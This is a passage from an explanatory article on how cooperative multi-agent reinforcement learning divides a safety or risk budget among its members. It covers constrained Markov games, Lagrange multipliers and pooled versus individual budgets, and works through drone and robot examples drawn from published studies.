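# How cooperative AI systems divide safety risk among their members

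## What is a safety budget, and what does it mean for a team to have one?

A safety budget is a limit on the harm that an artificial agent may cause, on average, while it does its work. The idea belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical scores. Engineers who want a robot to be both useful and safe can score what it achieves and what goes wrong separately, and set a limit on the second score. With a single robot, they have little else to decide beyond how high to set the limit. A team working toward a common result raises a further problem, because the same total harm can be spread evenly among its members or fall almost entirely on one.

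### Two robots and a gate

In *Dual-Quadruped Collaborative Transportation in Narrow Environments via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Lei, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained two four-legged robots to carry a rigid object through a narrow gate. Each robot is an agent, meaning it repeatedly observes its surroundings and picks an action, here a speed and a rate of turn. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick an action based on what it observes, and the two policies together are the joint policy.

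The reward is a number that training tries to maximize. The two robots share a single reward, called a team reward. They get 1 point for each step that brings them nearer their destination and 10 points for reaching it. Cost is a second number, which rises when something unsafe or harmful happens. Lei and colleagues add 5 units of cost for every sensor point on a robot that registers a collision, and 1 unit whenever the robots push in opposite directions along the object they carry. The safety budget is the maximum expected cost that the joint policy may accumulate.

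Reward and cost are kept as separate numbers because subtracting the cost from the reward can lead training to favour unsafe behaviour. With the weights above, a run that reaches the destination after one contact would score 10 − 5 = 5 on those two items, which beats standing still, so training would favour the run with the contact. A heavier penalty might fix this case but cause problems in another. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) notes that a weighted sum needs tuning, and that even then it does not guarantee that the policy stays within the limit.

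The results for the robots at the gate support this, at least for one scenario. In 30 simulated runs, two methods that used only penalties for safety collided 83% and 90% of the time. Of three methods with an explicit limit on cost, one collided in 7% of runs and the other two never collided. But one of those two got the object to its destination in only 7% of runs. A robot that never approaches the gate stays within any budget, so the limit makes sense only alongside a reward.

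### The constrained Markov game

In *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (2021), Gu, Kuba and colleagues formalized the problem for teams. They extended the constrained Markov decision process, a single-agent model that Eitan Altman set out in 1999, to what they call a constrained Markov game.

The game runs in steps. At time t the world is in some state s_t. Every agent i picks an action a_t^i according to its own policy, and together these form the joint action **a**_t. The team receives one reward, R(s_t, **a**_t), and each agent i incurs its own cost, C_i(s_t, a_t^i). The world then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the present state and the joint action (this is what "Markov" means). The task is to find the joint policy π that solves

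$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,\mathbf{a}_t)\Big]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad J_i(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}C_i(s_t,a_t^i)\Big]\le d_i\quad\text{for every agent } i.$$

The symbol 𝔼 stands for the average over all random outcomes under the joint policy. The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, gives later steps less weight. Agent i's budget is d_i. Gu and colleagues allow each agent several kinds of cost, each with its own limit, but one kind is enough to show the structure. A joint policy is feasible if it respects every limit.

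In these formulas, the costs are indexed by agent but the reward is not, so the team maximizes one shared reward while keeping each member's cost under a separate limit. Joint policies that meet every limit are ranked only by team reward, whether they spread the cost evenly or concentrate it on a single agent.

Agent i's cost at any moment depends on its own action and on the state of the world, which the other agents help to shape. An agent can therefore use up its budget partly because of what its teammates did. Gu and colleagues give the example of a car that crosses on a red light. The other cars may be in no danger at that instant, but the disruption to traffic can endanger them soon afterwards.

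### One budget each, or one for all

In Gu and colleagues' game, each agent has its own budget, and an agent that needs less than its budget cannot transfer the remainder to another. The alternative is a pooled budget, a single limit for the whole team that every member's cost counts toward. One constraint on the team's cost, J_C(π) ≤ D, then replaces the individual constraints J_i(π) ≤ d_i.

Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration*, argue for a pooled budget because safety in a cooperative team is a property of the whole team, since a collision between two members may make the entire mission fail. Zheng, Singh and Mangharam (2026), in *SafeDiSTL*, add a practical reason. If three robots carry one rigid load and it hits an obstacle, it is hard to tell which robot's budget the collision should count against.

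Both arguments fit collisions better than they fit harm that stays with one member. *Distributed Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning under Coupled Policies* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies transmitters in a wireless network that together try to deliver as many data packets as possible, while each has its own transmission budget. It is easy to tell which transmitter sent a signal. Members can also share a budget even when each one's contribution is clear. Buildings on one power grid, for example, each have their own consumption but share the grid's capacity.

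When costs can be added up and the pooled budget D equals the sum of the individual budgets, every joint policy that keeps each member within its own limit also keeps the team within D. The reverse does not hold, because under the pooled budget one member may use nearly all of D by itself.

### What a limit on the average lets through

All these budgets limit expected cost, so a policy can stay within budget and still cause accidents. Suppose that a robot's cost is 1 if it crashes during a shift and 0 if it does not. Its expected cost per shift is then the probability of a crash. A budget of 0.01 allows a policy that crashes in one shift out of a hundred on average, which means about ten crashes over a thousand shifts.

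The average also doesn't show how severe individual accidents are. A policy that causes a 1-unit scrape on every shift has the same expected cost as one that causes a 100-unit disaster on one shift in a hundred. The best policy under such a limit is sometimes random. If a fast route ends in a crash 2% of the time, a slow route never does, and the budget is 1%, the robot does best to pick one of the two at random, with equal probability, before each trip. Kushwaha and colleagues attribute to Altman the general result that an optimal policy may have to choose actions at random to meet its limits exactly.

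Some limits are stricter than a limit on expected cost. One kind restricts the average cost over the worst few per cent of cases, which makes rare disasters count for more. Another forbids violations at any step. Amato (2026), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, calls limits on expected cost "soft" and step-by-step limits "hard". An engineer can enforce a hard limit with a shield, which is separate software that blocks or corrects an unsafe action before the agent carries it out. In *Enabling Safety-Critical Wireless Communications via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), drones with this kind of shield had no collisions. The two methods in the comparison without a shield ended with collision rates of a few per cent, although one of them was trained under a cost constraint.

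Hard limits also have drawbacks. *STEMS* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) checks every action of every building in a group against three limits: the safe range of its battery, its own power capacity and the capacity of the grid. If an action would break one of them, the system looks for the nearest action that breaks none. Sometimes no such action exists, and the system takes emergency measures such as stopping the battery from charging. Zhang and colleagues report 65% fewer safety violations than other learning methods, so some violations remain. Methods of this kind also tend to need a good model of the system in advance, as Amato notes of those from control theory.

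Limits on expected cost are less strict. They suit any harm that people can tolerate in small amounts, and the mathematics behind them is well understood, so they remain the most common kind in research on safe reinforcement learning. They also raise most directly the question of how to divide risk among a team's members, because a team can use up a budget for expected harm.

### Slack, binding budgets and the multiplier

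Slack is the part of a budget that a team's chosen joint policy leaves unused. A budget is binding when the team uses all of it and would achieve more with a larger one. A budget with no slack may still not be binding, because if a task needs exactly the 10 units available, an eleventh would change nothing.

The multiplier is the penalty subtracted from the team reward for each unit of cost. The optimization adjusts this penalty until the team stays within its budget, rather than imposing the budget as a hard limit. The penalty rises when the team exceeds its budget and falls, to zero if necessary, when there is slack. At the optimum, the multiplier measures how much more reward the team would get per unit of extra budget. With a multiplier of 2, for example, raising the budget by 0.1 would add roughly 0.2 to the reward. If the budget has slack, the multiplier is zero because a larger budget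 wouldn't increase the reward.

Individual budgets give each agent its own multiplier, and these multipliers can differ widely, whereas a pooled budget has one multiplier for the whole team. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) uses a pooled budget, with a method that predicts each agent's cost separately and then applies the same multiplier to every agent.

### Where such teams occur

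Most of the work is in simulation. *CARGO* (2026) deals with automated cars that merge into traffic on a main road, each with its own cost function. Human-driven cars share the road, but in the model they don't learn and have no cost function. Zheng and colleagues tested a pooled budget on the transport of a shared load, on robots that must stay connected while they navigate, and on a network of traffic controls. The largest teams are made up of buildings. In *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus*, Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson (2026) simulated up to 1,000 of them under one grid limit. The limit applies to long-run average consumption, so a brief spike is acceptable if quieter hours make up for it. When the buildings could not communicate, they still kept to the limit, but only by putting off their demand for electricity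 indefinitely.

Lei and colleagues also tested their two robots in the laboratory, where the pair carried a 1.2-metre object through a gate, round the corner of a corridor and between scattered obstacles. The robots got their positions from a motion-capture system, which they would not have in a warehouse.

"Safety" has a narrow sense here, since a safety budget covers only the harms that somebody has decided to count as cost. Amato contrasts this with the wider debate on AI safety, which also covers many AI systems working at cross purposes, or cooperating in ways that hurt outsiders.

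### Three drones

A small example shows the problem of division. Three drones, A, B and C, fly for one team, and their flights differ only in what they earn.

| Drone | Team reward per flight | Cost per flight | Individual budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Each flight carries a risk, measured as expected cost, that falls on the drone making the flight. There are 6 flight slots, and any drone can take any slot. The three budgets together would cover 12 flights, so at least half of the permitted risk will go unused.

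Anyone can work out from the table which division of the flights the optimization chooses. Deciding which division is fair also requires a view about whose risk matters and how to add it up. Fairness becomes a pressing question when people bear the risk of each drone crashing, such as an owner who pays for the wreck or the people who live under its route.

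## Why does maximizing the team's result use up some budgets and spare others?

The best plan for the three drones fills the six slots with the highest-earning flights first. A's flights earn the most, so A flies four times and uses its whole budget of 4. B takes the remaining two slots and has 2 units of its budget left, while C doesn't fly and has all 4 units left. This plan earns 4 × 5 + 2 × 3 = 26. Two flights each would also stay within every budget, but would earn only 10 + 6 + 2 = 18.

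Sorting flights by pay works here because every flight takes one slot and uses one unit of budget. For larger problems, the usual method is to assign each limit a penalty per unit used, and these penalties explain why some budgets run out while others go untouched.

### Complementary slackness

Take the problem from the constrained Markov game: maximize the team reward J(π) while each agent's expected cost J_i(π) stays at or below its budget d_i. Give each budget a multiplier λ_i that is zero or more, and define the Lagrangian

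$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J(\pi)+\sum_i \lambda_i\,\big(d_i-J_i(\pi)\big).$$

The bracket is agent i's slack. The Lagrangian therefore adds λ_i to the team reward for each unit of budget that agent i leaves unused and subtracts λ_i for each unit over the limit.

Now let g(λ) be the highest value that the Lagrangian reaches over all joint policies, including those that break the budgets. It can't be lower than the reward of the best feasible policy π\*, because π\* is among the candidates and its payments for slack are never negative. So every set of multipliers gives a ceiling on what the team can earn, and the best multipliers, λ\*, give the lowest ceiling. Suppose that this lowest ceiling equals what the team can actually earn, a condition that mathematicians call strong duality. Then

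$$J(\pi^*)=g(\lambda^*)\;\ge\;J(\pi^*)+\sum_i\lambda_i^*\big(d_i-J_i(\pi^*)\big)\;\ge\;J(\pi^*).$$

The two ends are the same, so the sum in the middle is zero. None of its terms can be negative, so each of them is zero:

$$\lambda_i^*\,\big(d_i-J_i(\pi^*)\big)=0\quad\text{for every agent } i.$$

This is complementary slackness, which Boyd, Vandenberghe and Nobel prove the same way for minimization problems in *Convex Optimization*. A product is zero only if one of its factors is zero, so an agent with a positive multiplier has no slack. The Lagrangian includes a reward for unused budget, but at the optimum the rate of that reward is zero for every agent with budget left.

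Complementary slackness is one of the four Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions for an optimum. The other three are that the plan respects every limit, that no multiplier is negative, and that no small change to the plan would raise the Lagrangian. William Karush set out the conditions in his 1939 master's thesis, and Harold Kuhn and Albert Tucker published them in 1951.

### Solving the drone example

Those conditions are enough to solve the drone problem. Its constraints are the three budgets and the six slots, so the slots need a multiplier too. Each flight uses one slot and one unit of the drone's own budget. If the optimal plan includes flights by a drone, its reward per flight must equal the slot multiplier plus the multiplier on its budget. If the reward were higher, adding a flight would raise the Lagrangian, and if it were lower, removing a flight would raise it.

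B flies and has slack, so its multiplier is 0 and each slot must be worth the 3 that B earns per flight. A earns 5 per flight, so its multiplier is 5 − 3 = 2. C also has slack and a multiplier of 0, but it stays on the ground because its flight would earn 1 and use a slot worth 3. At these values, the six slots and A's four units of budget are together worth 6 × 3 + 4 × 2 = 26. The plan earns this ceiling, g(λ), so no other plan can earn more.

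Re-solving the problem with one thing changed at a time confirms the prices.

| Change | Best plan (A-B-C) | Team reward | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4-2-0 | 26 | – |
| A's budget is 5 | 5-1-0 | 28 | +2 |
| B's budget is 5 | 4-2-0 | 26 | 0 |
| C's budget is 5 | 4-2-0 | 26 | 0 |
| There is a seventh slot | 4-3-0 | 29 | +3 |
| C has to fly once | 4-1-1 | 24 | −2 |

A's fifth flight earns 5, but it takes a slot from B that earned 3, so the team gains only 2. The last row shows how far C is from being worth a slot. LINDO's *Analyzing Solutions*, a textbook chapter from a maker of optimization software, calls this figure the "reduced cost", which is the value of the resources an activity would use minus what it would earn. The chapter's example is a factory that makes two of three possible products. The factory doesn't make the third, video recorders, because each one would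 use resources worth 3 more than the profit on it.

The Lagrange multipliers alone don't determine the division. With a multiplier of 3 on slots and 2 on A's budget, flights by A and by B each add zero to the Lagrangian, so it is equally high for any number of them. Complementary slackness narrows the choice to four flights by A and two by B, because A's budget and the slots both have positive multipliers and the plan must therefore use both in full. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same difficulty for a single learning agent. The agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a third place. No fixed set of weights on the three rewards can ensure that it learns to do so.

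The multipliers also hold only over a certain range. If A's budget rises to 6, A takes every slot and the team earns 30. A seventh unit would add nothing because no slot is left. Cutting A's budget to 3 and then to 2 lowers the team's total by 2 each time. Cutting it to 1 lowers the total by another 4, because B has by then reached its own limit and the free slot goes to C. Boyd and colleagues show that, under strong duality, loosening a limit gains at most the multiplier times the change, and tightening it loses at least that much.

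At a budget of exactly 6, A has no slack. One unit less would lower the team's result by 2, and one unit more would not raise it. Any multiplier for A between 0 and 2 therefore satisfies the conditions.

### Do the prices hold for agents that learn?

The drone problem is a linear program, meaning the reward and all the limits are weighted sums. Strong duality holds for every linear program that has an optimal solution. Learned policies are more complicated, but *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that strong duality also holds for them if one controller chooses all the actions, the rewards are bounded, and some policy stays strictly inside every limit.

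The proof relies on mixing policies, as the robot did when it chose at random between a fast and a slow route to use its budget exactly. Because policies can be mixed, the best reward doesn't jump as a budget grows, and each extra unit of budget adds no more reward than the one before it.

*On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Huang and Zhou, 2024) showed that the proof fails for agents that randomize separately. For example, suppose two drones earn 10 if both fly and nothing otherwise. Each flight uses 1 unit of a drone's budget, and each drone may use 0.5 on average. If one coin toss decides for both, they fly together half the time and earn 5 on average. If each drone tosses its own coin, they fly together only a quarter of the time and earn 2.5. The lowest ceiling that any multipliers give is 5 in both cases, but reaching it takes a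 joint plan that the independent drones can't carry out. A random signal that both drones could observe would let them do so.

For teams of independent learners, then, the multipliers are a rough guide and the exact equations above may not hold. But one part of the argument doesn't depend on duality. If the best plan leaves slack in a budget, then after tightening that budget by less than the slack, the same plan is still allowed and still the best.

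### Where slack comes from

B and C have budget left over because the three drones share six slots, which run out before the budgets do. Without a limit on slots, all three drones would fly four times, the team would earn 36, and the multipliers would be 5 for A, 3 for B and 1 for C. Every member uses its full budget when one more unit of risk from any of them would still increase the team's earnings and no other limit prevents it.

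Small budgets alone can also force an even division. If each drone had a budget of 2, the team could fill the six slots only if each drone flew twice, and it would earn 18. An engineer has to know the number of slots when setting these budgets.

Slack also appears when a member has nothing more to gain from using its budget. Suppose slots are unlimited but B has only two parcels to deliver. B flies twice and has 2 units of its budget left. A third, empty flight would add no reward, but it would not lower the result either, because B is still under its limit. Plans in which B flies empty until its budget runs out are therefore also optimal. To rule them out, an engineer has to add a small penalty for using the budget, even below the limit.

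A third cause is that members can replace one another. If any one of three drones can watch a site alone, two budgets go unused, and the objective alone doesn't determine which two.

The last cause is that, in Gu and colleagues' game, one agent's action can raise the costs its teammates incur later. Suppose that in the drone example each flight by B now disturbs the air on A's route and adds 1 to A's cost, so B's flights draw on A's budget as well as its own. The best plan becomes 4-0-2, which earns 22. B earns three times as much per flight as C, but C flies twice while B stays on the ground with its own budget untouched, because A's multiplier has risen from 2 to 4.

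### When several divisions are equally good

Team reward is the only criterion for ranking plans that stay within every budget, so a plan gets no credit for leaving budget unspent or for treating the members alike.

This is clearest when plans tie. Suppose that every drone earned 3 per flight. The team could divide six flights among three drones, with at most four each, in 19 ways, and all of them would earn 18. These plans include 2-2-2 and every ordering of 4-2-0, and the software determines which one the team gets. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, moves from corner to corner of the set of allowed plans, so it would end at one of the six orderings of 4-2-0, which are the corners of this tied set. An interior-point method approaches through the middle of the set and would arrive at 2-2-2, though many commercial solvers then move the answer to a corner by default.

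Demeulemeester, Goossens and colleagues (2023), in *Fair integer programming under dichotomous and cardinal preferences*, tested two commercial solvers, Gurobi and CPLEX, on a problem of this kind. A school has three places left and five applicants, two of whom are twins who will come only together. It can admit the twins and any one of the others, or the three others. At their default settings, both solvers always chose the three others, whatever order the researchers entered the variables in, so the twins were excluded "for no clear reason". A lottery could have given every child a 60% chance by choosing the three others 40% of the time and each of the remaining three options 20%.

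The same thing happens in kidney exchanges, where patients whose own donors are incompatible swap donors. Programmes usually aim to arrange as many transplants as possible, and often many different plans reach the maximum. Farnadi, St-Arnaud and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Fairness in Kidney Exchange Programs*, point out that programmes carry out whichever plan the algorithm returns, which depends heavily on the order of the data and on implementation details. They propose listing the best plans and drawing one at random, with the odds set to make patients' chances as similar as possible. This loses no transplants, though listing every best plan can take a great deal of computing. A lottery can't always make the chances exactly equal, and Demeulemeester and colleagues give an example with four people and three tied plans in which none does.

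Exact ties are probably uncommon when the rewards are estimated from noisy data, but near ties raise the same problem. Suppose B earned 3 per flight and C earned 2.99. B would still take both of the slots that A leaves, and all their risk, even though the team would earn only 0.01 less if B and C took one flight each. Hardly any reward estimate is that accurate. Farnadi and colleagues' method can also draw from plans that fall short of the best by some chosen amount, which would bring B and C closer to an equal chance. This would not help much in the original example, since 4-2-0 is the only plan that earns 26 and the even division earns 8 less.

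### Does a high multiplier mean unfair treatment?

In the original example, A has the only positive multiplier and also runs the most risk, but a high multiplier does not necessarily mean that a member is carrying more than its share.

With other figures, a drone's multiplier may not match its share of the team's risk. If A's budget is cut to 1 and the other two stay at 4, the best plan becomes 1-4-1, with a multiplier of 4 for A and 2 for B. A flies once and B flies four times, yet A's multiplier is twice as high because its small budget keeps the team's best earner on the ground most of the time, and one more flight by A would be worth a lot. If instead all three drones earn 3 and the solver returns 4-2-0, A runs two-thirds of the team's risk but has a multiplier of zero, because another drone could take over any of its extra flights at no loss.

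Both results occur because a multiplier measures how much the team would gain from a looser limit, not how much a crash would harm A's owner. In the original example, A's multiplier would still be 2 even if A's owner had no insurance and a crash would bankrupt them.

A positive multiplier implies that the member runs all the risk its budget allows. How much risk that is depends on the budget someone chose. A very high multiplier may also mean that the limit is nearly impossible to meet. In *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021), a single agent has a separate multiplier for every state. The multiplier is zero where the limit makes no difference, settles at a positive finite value where the agent is right at the limit, and keeps growing during training where no policy can meet the limit. For budgets that a team shares, *Who Bears the Burden?* (2026) starts from a similar gap, since one multiplier can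 enforce the total without determining how to divide the penalty among the members.

Using a multiplier in the ordinary engineering way, to decide which limit to loosen, may harm A more than mistaking it for a measure of unfairness, which would at least draw attention to A. In *Everywhere Learning*, Boero, Hounie and colleagues (2026) train models under a limit on the error at every data point. They cap the multipliers, which in effect loosens the few limits that constrain the model most and leaves the rest unchanged. This may well be sensible for data points, but with the drones it would loosen A's limit first, because only A's limit has a positive multiplier. A would go from four flights to five and then six, the team's reward would rise from 26 to 28 and then 30, and A would end up with all the risk.

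Someone who wants to protect A can use the same multiplier to calculate how much doing so would lower the team's result. Each of the first two flights moved from A to B lowers the result by 2. Moving both lowers it by 4 and leaves B in A's old position, with four flights and no budget left.

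## What changes when members draw on one shared budget?

With an individual risk budget of 4, drone A stops after four flights, although its fifth would earn more than any flight by drone B. Under a shared budget, A can make that fifth flight, and the team has to decide how to divide the total risk among its members.

Engineers who plan routes for vehicles call this problem risk allocation. Masahiro Ono and Brian Williams first worked it out in 2008 for a single vehicle. Their example is a racing driver who wants to finish as fast as possible while limiting the chance of hitting a wall to 0.1%. Driving close to the wall saves more time at a corner than on a straight, so the best plan uses most of the permitted risk at the corner. *Market-based Risk Allocation for Multi-agent Systems* (Ono and Williams, 2009) extends this approach to teams, dividing the permitted risk among members as the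 earlier work divided it among stretches of road.

### Splitting one cap into personal caps

Ono and Williams start from a cap S on the probability that at least one member fails, which suits missions that need every member. If F_i is the event that agent i fails, the cap is

$$\Pr[F_1\cup F_2\cup\dots\cup F_n]\le S.$$

This is awkward to plan with, because it ties every agent's plan to all the others. Boole's inequality separates them:

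$$\Pr[F_1\cup\dots\cup F_n]\;\le\;\Pr[F_1]+\dots+\Pr[F_n].$$

By Boole's inequality, the chance that at least one agent fails is at most the sum of the agents' individual chances of failing, because the sum counts a run twice if two agents fail in it. So if each agent has a cap Δ_i on its chance of failing, and the caps sum to at most S, the team stays within S as long as every agent stays within its cap. With S at 0.1%, three agents could get 0.04%, 0.03% and 0.03%, or one could get the full 0.1% and the others 0%. The inequality holds for every such split and gives no reason to prefer one.

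If each crash has a cost of 1 and nothing else has a cost, the team's total expected cost equals the sum of crash probabilities in Boole's inequality. The chance of at least one crash is never more than that sum, so a shared budget that limits expected cost to S also limits that chance to S.

Adding the agents' failure probabilities gives the exact team risk only if no two agents ever fail in the same run. Otherwise the sum overstates the risk, which hardly matters for small caps but can for large ones. With S at 30%, three agents get 10% each under Boole's inequality, but they could have 11.2% each if their failures are independent. Gautier, Lacerda and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Unit Auctions for Allocating Chance-Constrained Resources*, avoid this excess caution by multiplying the agents' chances of staying within their limits, which requires independence. Taking logarithms turns the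 product into a sum, so the agents still draw on one additive budget.

Their experiments also show that agents can often overuse a shared resource when a planner limits only their average use. Simulated robots crossed a maze with a common stock of supplies for safer moves, and the chance of exceeding the stock was supposed to stay below 5%. When the planner only kept expected use within the stock, the robots exceeded it 25% to 50% of the time.

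### A price for risk

Let ℓ_i(Δ_i) be the smallest loss that agent i can achieve with a personal cap of Δ_i. Loss here means poor performance, such as lost time or wasted fuel, and not harm. The team's problem is

$$\min_{\Delta_1,\dots,\Delta_n}\;\sum_i \ell_i(\Delta_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i\Delta_i\le S.$$

With a multiplier p on the total, the Lagrangian is Σℓ_i(Δ_i) + p(ΣΔ_i − S). Apart from the constant pS, each term in it involves only one agent, so the problem falls apart into one small problem per agent:

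$$\min_{\Delta_i}\;\ell_i(\Delta_i)+p\,\Delta_i.$$

Each agent minimizes its own loss plus a penalty p for every unit of risk it takes. It keeps taking risk as long as the next unit would reduce its loss by more than p, and stops when the reduction equals p. In the best plan, the last unit of risk therefore reduces loss by the same amount for every agent that takes any. If it reduced one agent's loss by more, moving a little risk to that agent would improve the team's result.

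The argument depends on diminishing returns, meaning that each additional unit of risk reduces an agent's loss by less than the one before. In *Risk Allocation for Multi-agent Systems using Tâtonnement*, the longer technical report on the method, Ono and Williams (2009) prove this for vehicles with linear dynamics, bell-curve disturbances and a convex loss.

Someone still has to find the right price. The method does so in four steps:

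1. A central program announces a price.
2. Each agent solves its own problem at that price and reports how much risk it would take.
3. The program adds up the reports. It raises the price if the total is above S and lowers it if the total is below S.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the total equals S.

Economists call this kind of price adjustment tâtonnement, or a Walrasian auction. The price is a Lagrange multiplier, so it is zero when the agents use less than the cap allows. If the agents together need more than the cap S at every price, no plan meets the cap.

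The usual method in economics textbooks is to adjust the price in proportion to the excess demand. With eight agents, this took nearly 800 seconds on average, compared with 319 for solving the whole problem in one program. Ono and Williams replaced this with Brent's method, a standard routine for finding where a function crosses zero, which cut the time to 37.5 seconds.

*Decentralized Chance-constrained Finite-horizon Optimal Control for Multi-agent Systems* (2010) proves that its market for risk gives exactly the same optimal plan as central planning. The market is therefore a faster way to calculate the team's best plan and adds no separate standard for dividing risk. The payments exist only inside the calculation. No member owns the risk at the start, so no member receives anything for leaving it to another.

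### The tanker and the reconnaissance aircraft

Ono and Williams tried the method on two simulated, uncrewed aircraft at a forest fire. One is a tanker that drops water, and the other watches the fire with its sensors. Both work better when they fly low over the fire, but neither can hold its altitude exactly, so flying low risks hitting the ground. Losing either aircraft ends the mission, and the chance of losing at least one must not exceed 0.1%.

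The tanker got 99.2% of the permitted risk and the reconnaissance aircraft 0.8%. Each aircraft also divided its own share over its route, as the racing driver would. The tanker dived just before the fire, used 99.9% of its risk directly above it, and climbed away as fast as it could.

The lopsided split comes from a weight that the researchers chose. They made each unit of height above the fire count 100 times as much for the tanker as for the other aircraft. The two simulated aircraft are otherwise identical, so with equal weights they would have divided the risk evenly. Height plausibly matters more for a tanker than for a camera aircraft, but whoever sets that ratio also decides which aircraft is more likely to crash.

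### The drones with a pooled budget

If the three drones share a budget of 6 and have no personal limits, the budget alone caps the team at six flights, so the limit on slots no longer matters. A flies all six and the team earns 30, compared with 26 under individual budgets of 4. The total expected cost is 6 in both plans. A's own expected cost rises from 4 to 6, B's falls from 2 to 0, and C stays on the ground.

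The price of risk is 5, which is what A would earn with one more unit. At any price above 5, no drone would fly, and at any price below 5, A would fly without limit. No price leads the drones to request exactly 6 units, which is a problem for the market method. Brent's method needs total demand to change smoothly with the price, but here demand jumps at 5.

Diminishing returns give a smoother picture. Suppose that a drone that takes x units of risk earns 2v√x, where v is its value per flight from the original table: 5 for A, 3 for B and 1 for C. An extra unit of risk then adds reward at the rate v/√x. Each drone takes risk until that rate falls to the price p, so it takes x = (v/p)² units. The search for the price could go like this:

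| Price | A takes | B takes | C takes | Total | Next step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 6.25 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 8.75 | raise |
| 3 | 2.78 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 3.89 | lower |
| 2.5 | 4.00 | 1.44 | 0.16 | 5.60 | lower |
| 2.4 | 4.34 | 1.56 | 0.17 | 6.08 | raise |
| 2.42 | 4.29 | 1.54 | 0.17 | 6.00 | stop |

At a price of about 2.42, the team earns 28.98. Giving all the risk to A would earn only 24.49, less than the 25.46 from an even division, because A's later units of risk add so little. Diminishing returns therefore spread the risk among the drones, but very unevenly. Each drone's share is proportional to the square of its value per flight, so A, worth five times as much per flight as C, takes 25 times the risk.

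### Ten robots and one total

Parimi and Williams (2026), in *Risk-Bounded Multi-Agent Visual Navigation via Iterative Risk Allocation*, applied the idea to robots that navigate by camera. Their planner uses a map of waypoints, with learned estimates of the length and risk of each connection. Risk measures how close a robot comes to obstacles along its route, and the team shares one limit on the sum of its members' risks. Within that limit, the planner looks for routes that don't collide and have the shortest total length.

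The planner first divides the risk budget equally among the robots and looks for a route for each one that stays within its share. If a robot has no such route, the planner reallocates some of the budget. Parimi and Williams compared two ways of reallocating it.

The surplus-transfer method, EQUIRIS (short for "equitable risk-bounded search"), gives each stuck robot just enough budget for its safest route. It takes this from robots that have more than their own safest routes need. Suppose that three robots have 2 units each, and their safest routes need 3, 0 and 0. The method moves 1 unit to the first robot from whichever of the other two it reaches first, which leaves budgets of 3, 1 and 2. Because the order of a list decides which robot gives up budget, two robots with the same surplus can end up with different budgets.

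WALRIS, the market method, sets a price for risk. Each robot compares its current risk budget with a slightly larger one and a slightly smaller one, and picks whichever gives the lowest sum of route length and price times risk. The planner then adjusts the price, as in Ono and Williams's method.

The researchers tested both on 1,500 problems with teams of 5 or 10 robots, on a flat map and in four simulated indoor scenes. They set the risk limit at five levels, from the lowest total risk at which the team could complete its task to the total risk of the shortest routes. At the tightest limit, EQUIRIS succeeded in 74% of cases on the flat map and 76% indoors, while WALRIS did better. With a slightly looser limit, both succeeded almost every time. WALRIS also found shorter routes when the limit was moderate or generous, because EQUIRIS moves budget only to help a stuck robot, not to save time.

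In a further test, reported in the paper's supplement, Parimi and Williams gave ten robots equal budgets on the hardest problems and allowed no transfers. These teams never succeeded at any of the five levels. When the planner could move budget between robots, it succeeded at high rates whether or not the starting split was equal.

This is strong evidence against equal budgets where needs differ, because the plan fails if even one robot needs more than a tenth of the total. It is weaker evidence against individual budgets in general, because nobody tested fixed budgets matched to each robot's route. The result also means that starting with an equal split doesn't protect any of the robots, since the planner may undo it at the first difficulty.

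Both methods can miss a workable split. The limit applies to the risk that a learned model predicts, so the true risk may be higher.

### Does a tighter total make the plan more even?

Parimi and Williams recognize that pooling can put much of the risk on one robot. If a plan looks too aggressive for one robot, they suggest that the user can lower the team's total risk budget, which they expect to give "more conservative and balanced solutions". A lower total makes the team more cautious overall, but it doesn't necessarily divide the risk more evenly.

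In the drone example with diminishing returns, cutting the pooled budget from 6 to 3 halves every drone's risk. A's owner is better off, but A still takes 71% of the total risk and 25 times as much as C.

Tightening a shared budget can also make the division less even. Suppose again that earnings per flight are fixed, and that each drone has only four parcels to deliver. With a pooled budget of 12, every drone flies four times. With 6, A flies four times, B twice, and C not at all. With 4, only A flies, still four times, so its risk doesn't change until the total drops below 4.

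Parimi and Williams's argument for pooling has the same structure. In their example, one robot on a search-and-rescue team must enter a dangerous zone while the others stay in safe areas. At the tightest risk limit that still allows the mission, every robot takes its safest route, and the one in the dangerous zone carries nearly all of the risk. A looser limit would let the others take some risky shortcuts, which would spread the risk more widely.

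The claim holds in some cases. If the robot with the most risk is moving close to a wall to save a few seconds, a higher penalty on risk removes that risk first. The experiments don't show how common such cases are, because the results give only the robots' total risk, not each robot's share.

### Searching for the most productive split

The planners above know or estimate how much risk each route adds. Robots that learn by trial and error while carrying a load together have a harder problem, because their combined actions determine the cost. Lei and colleagues addressed this problem with the two four-legged robots at the gate. Their method limits how much each robot's new policy may add to the shared cost in a round of training. The two limits, c_a and c_b, must sum to d, the unused part of the team's budget.

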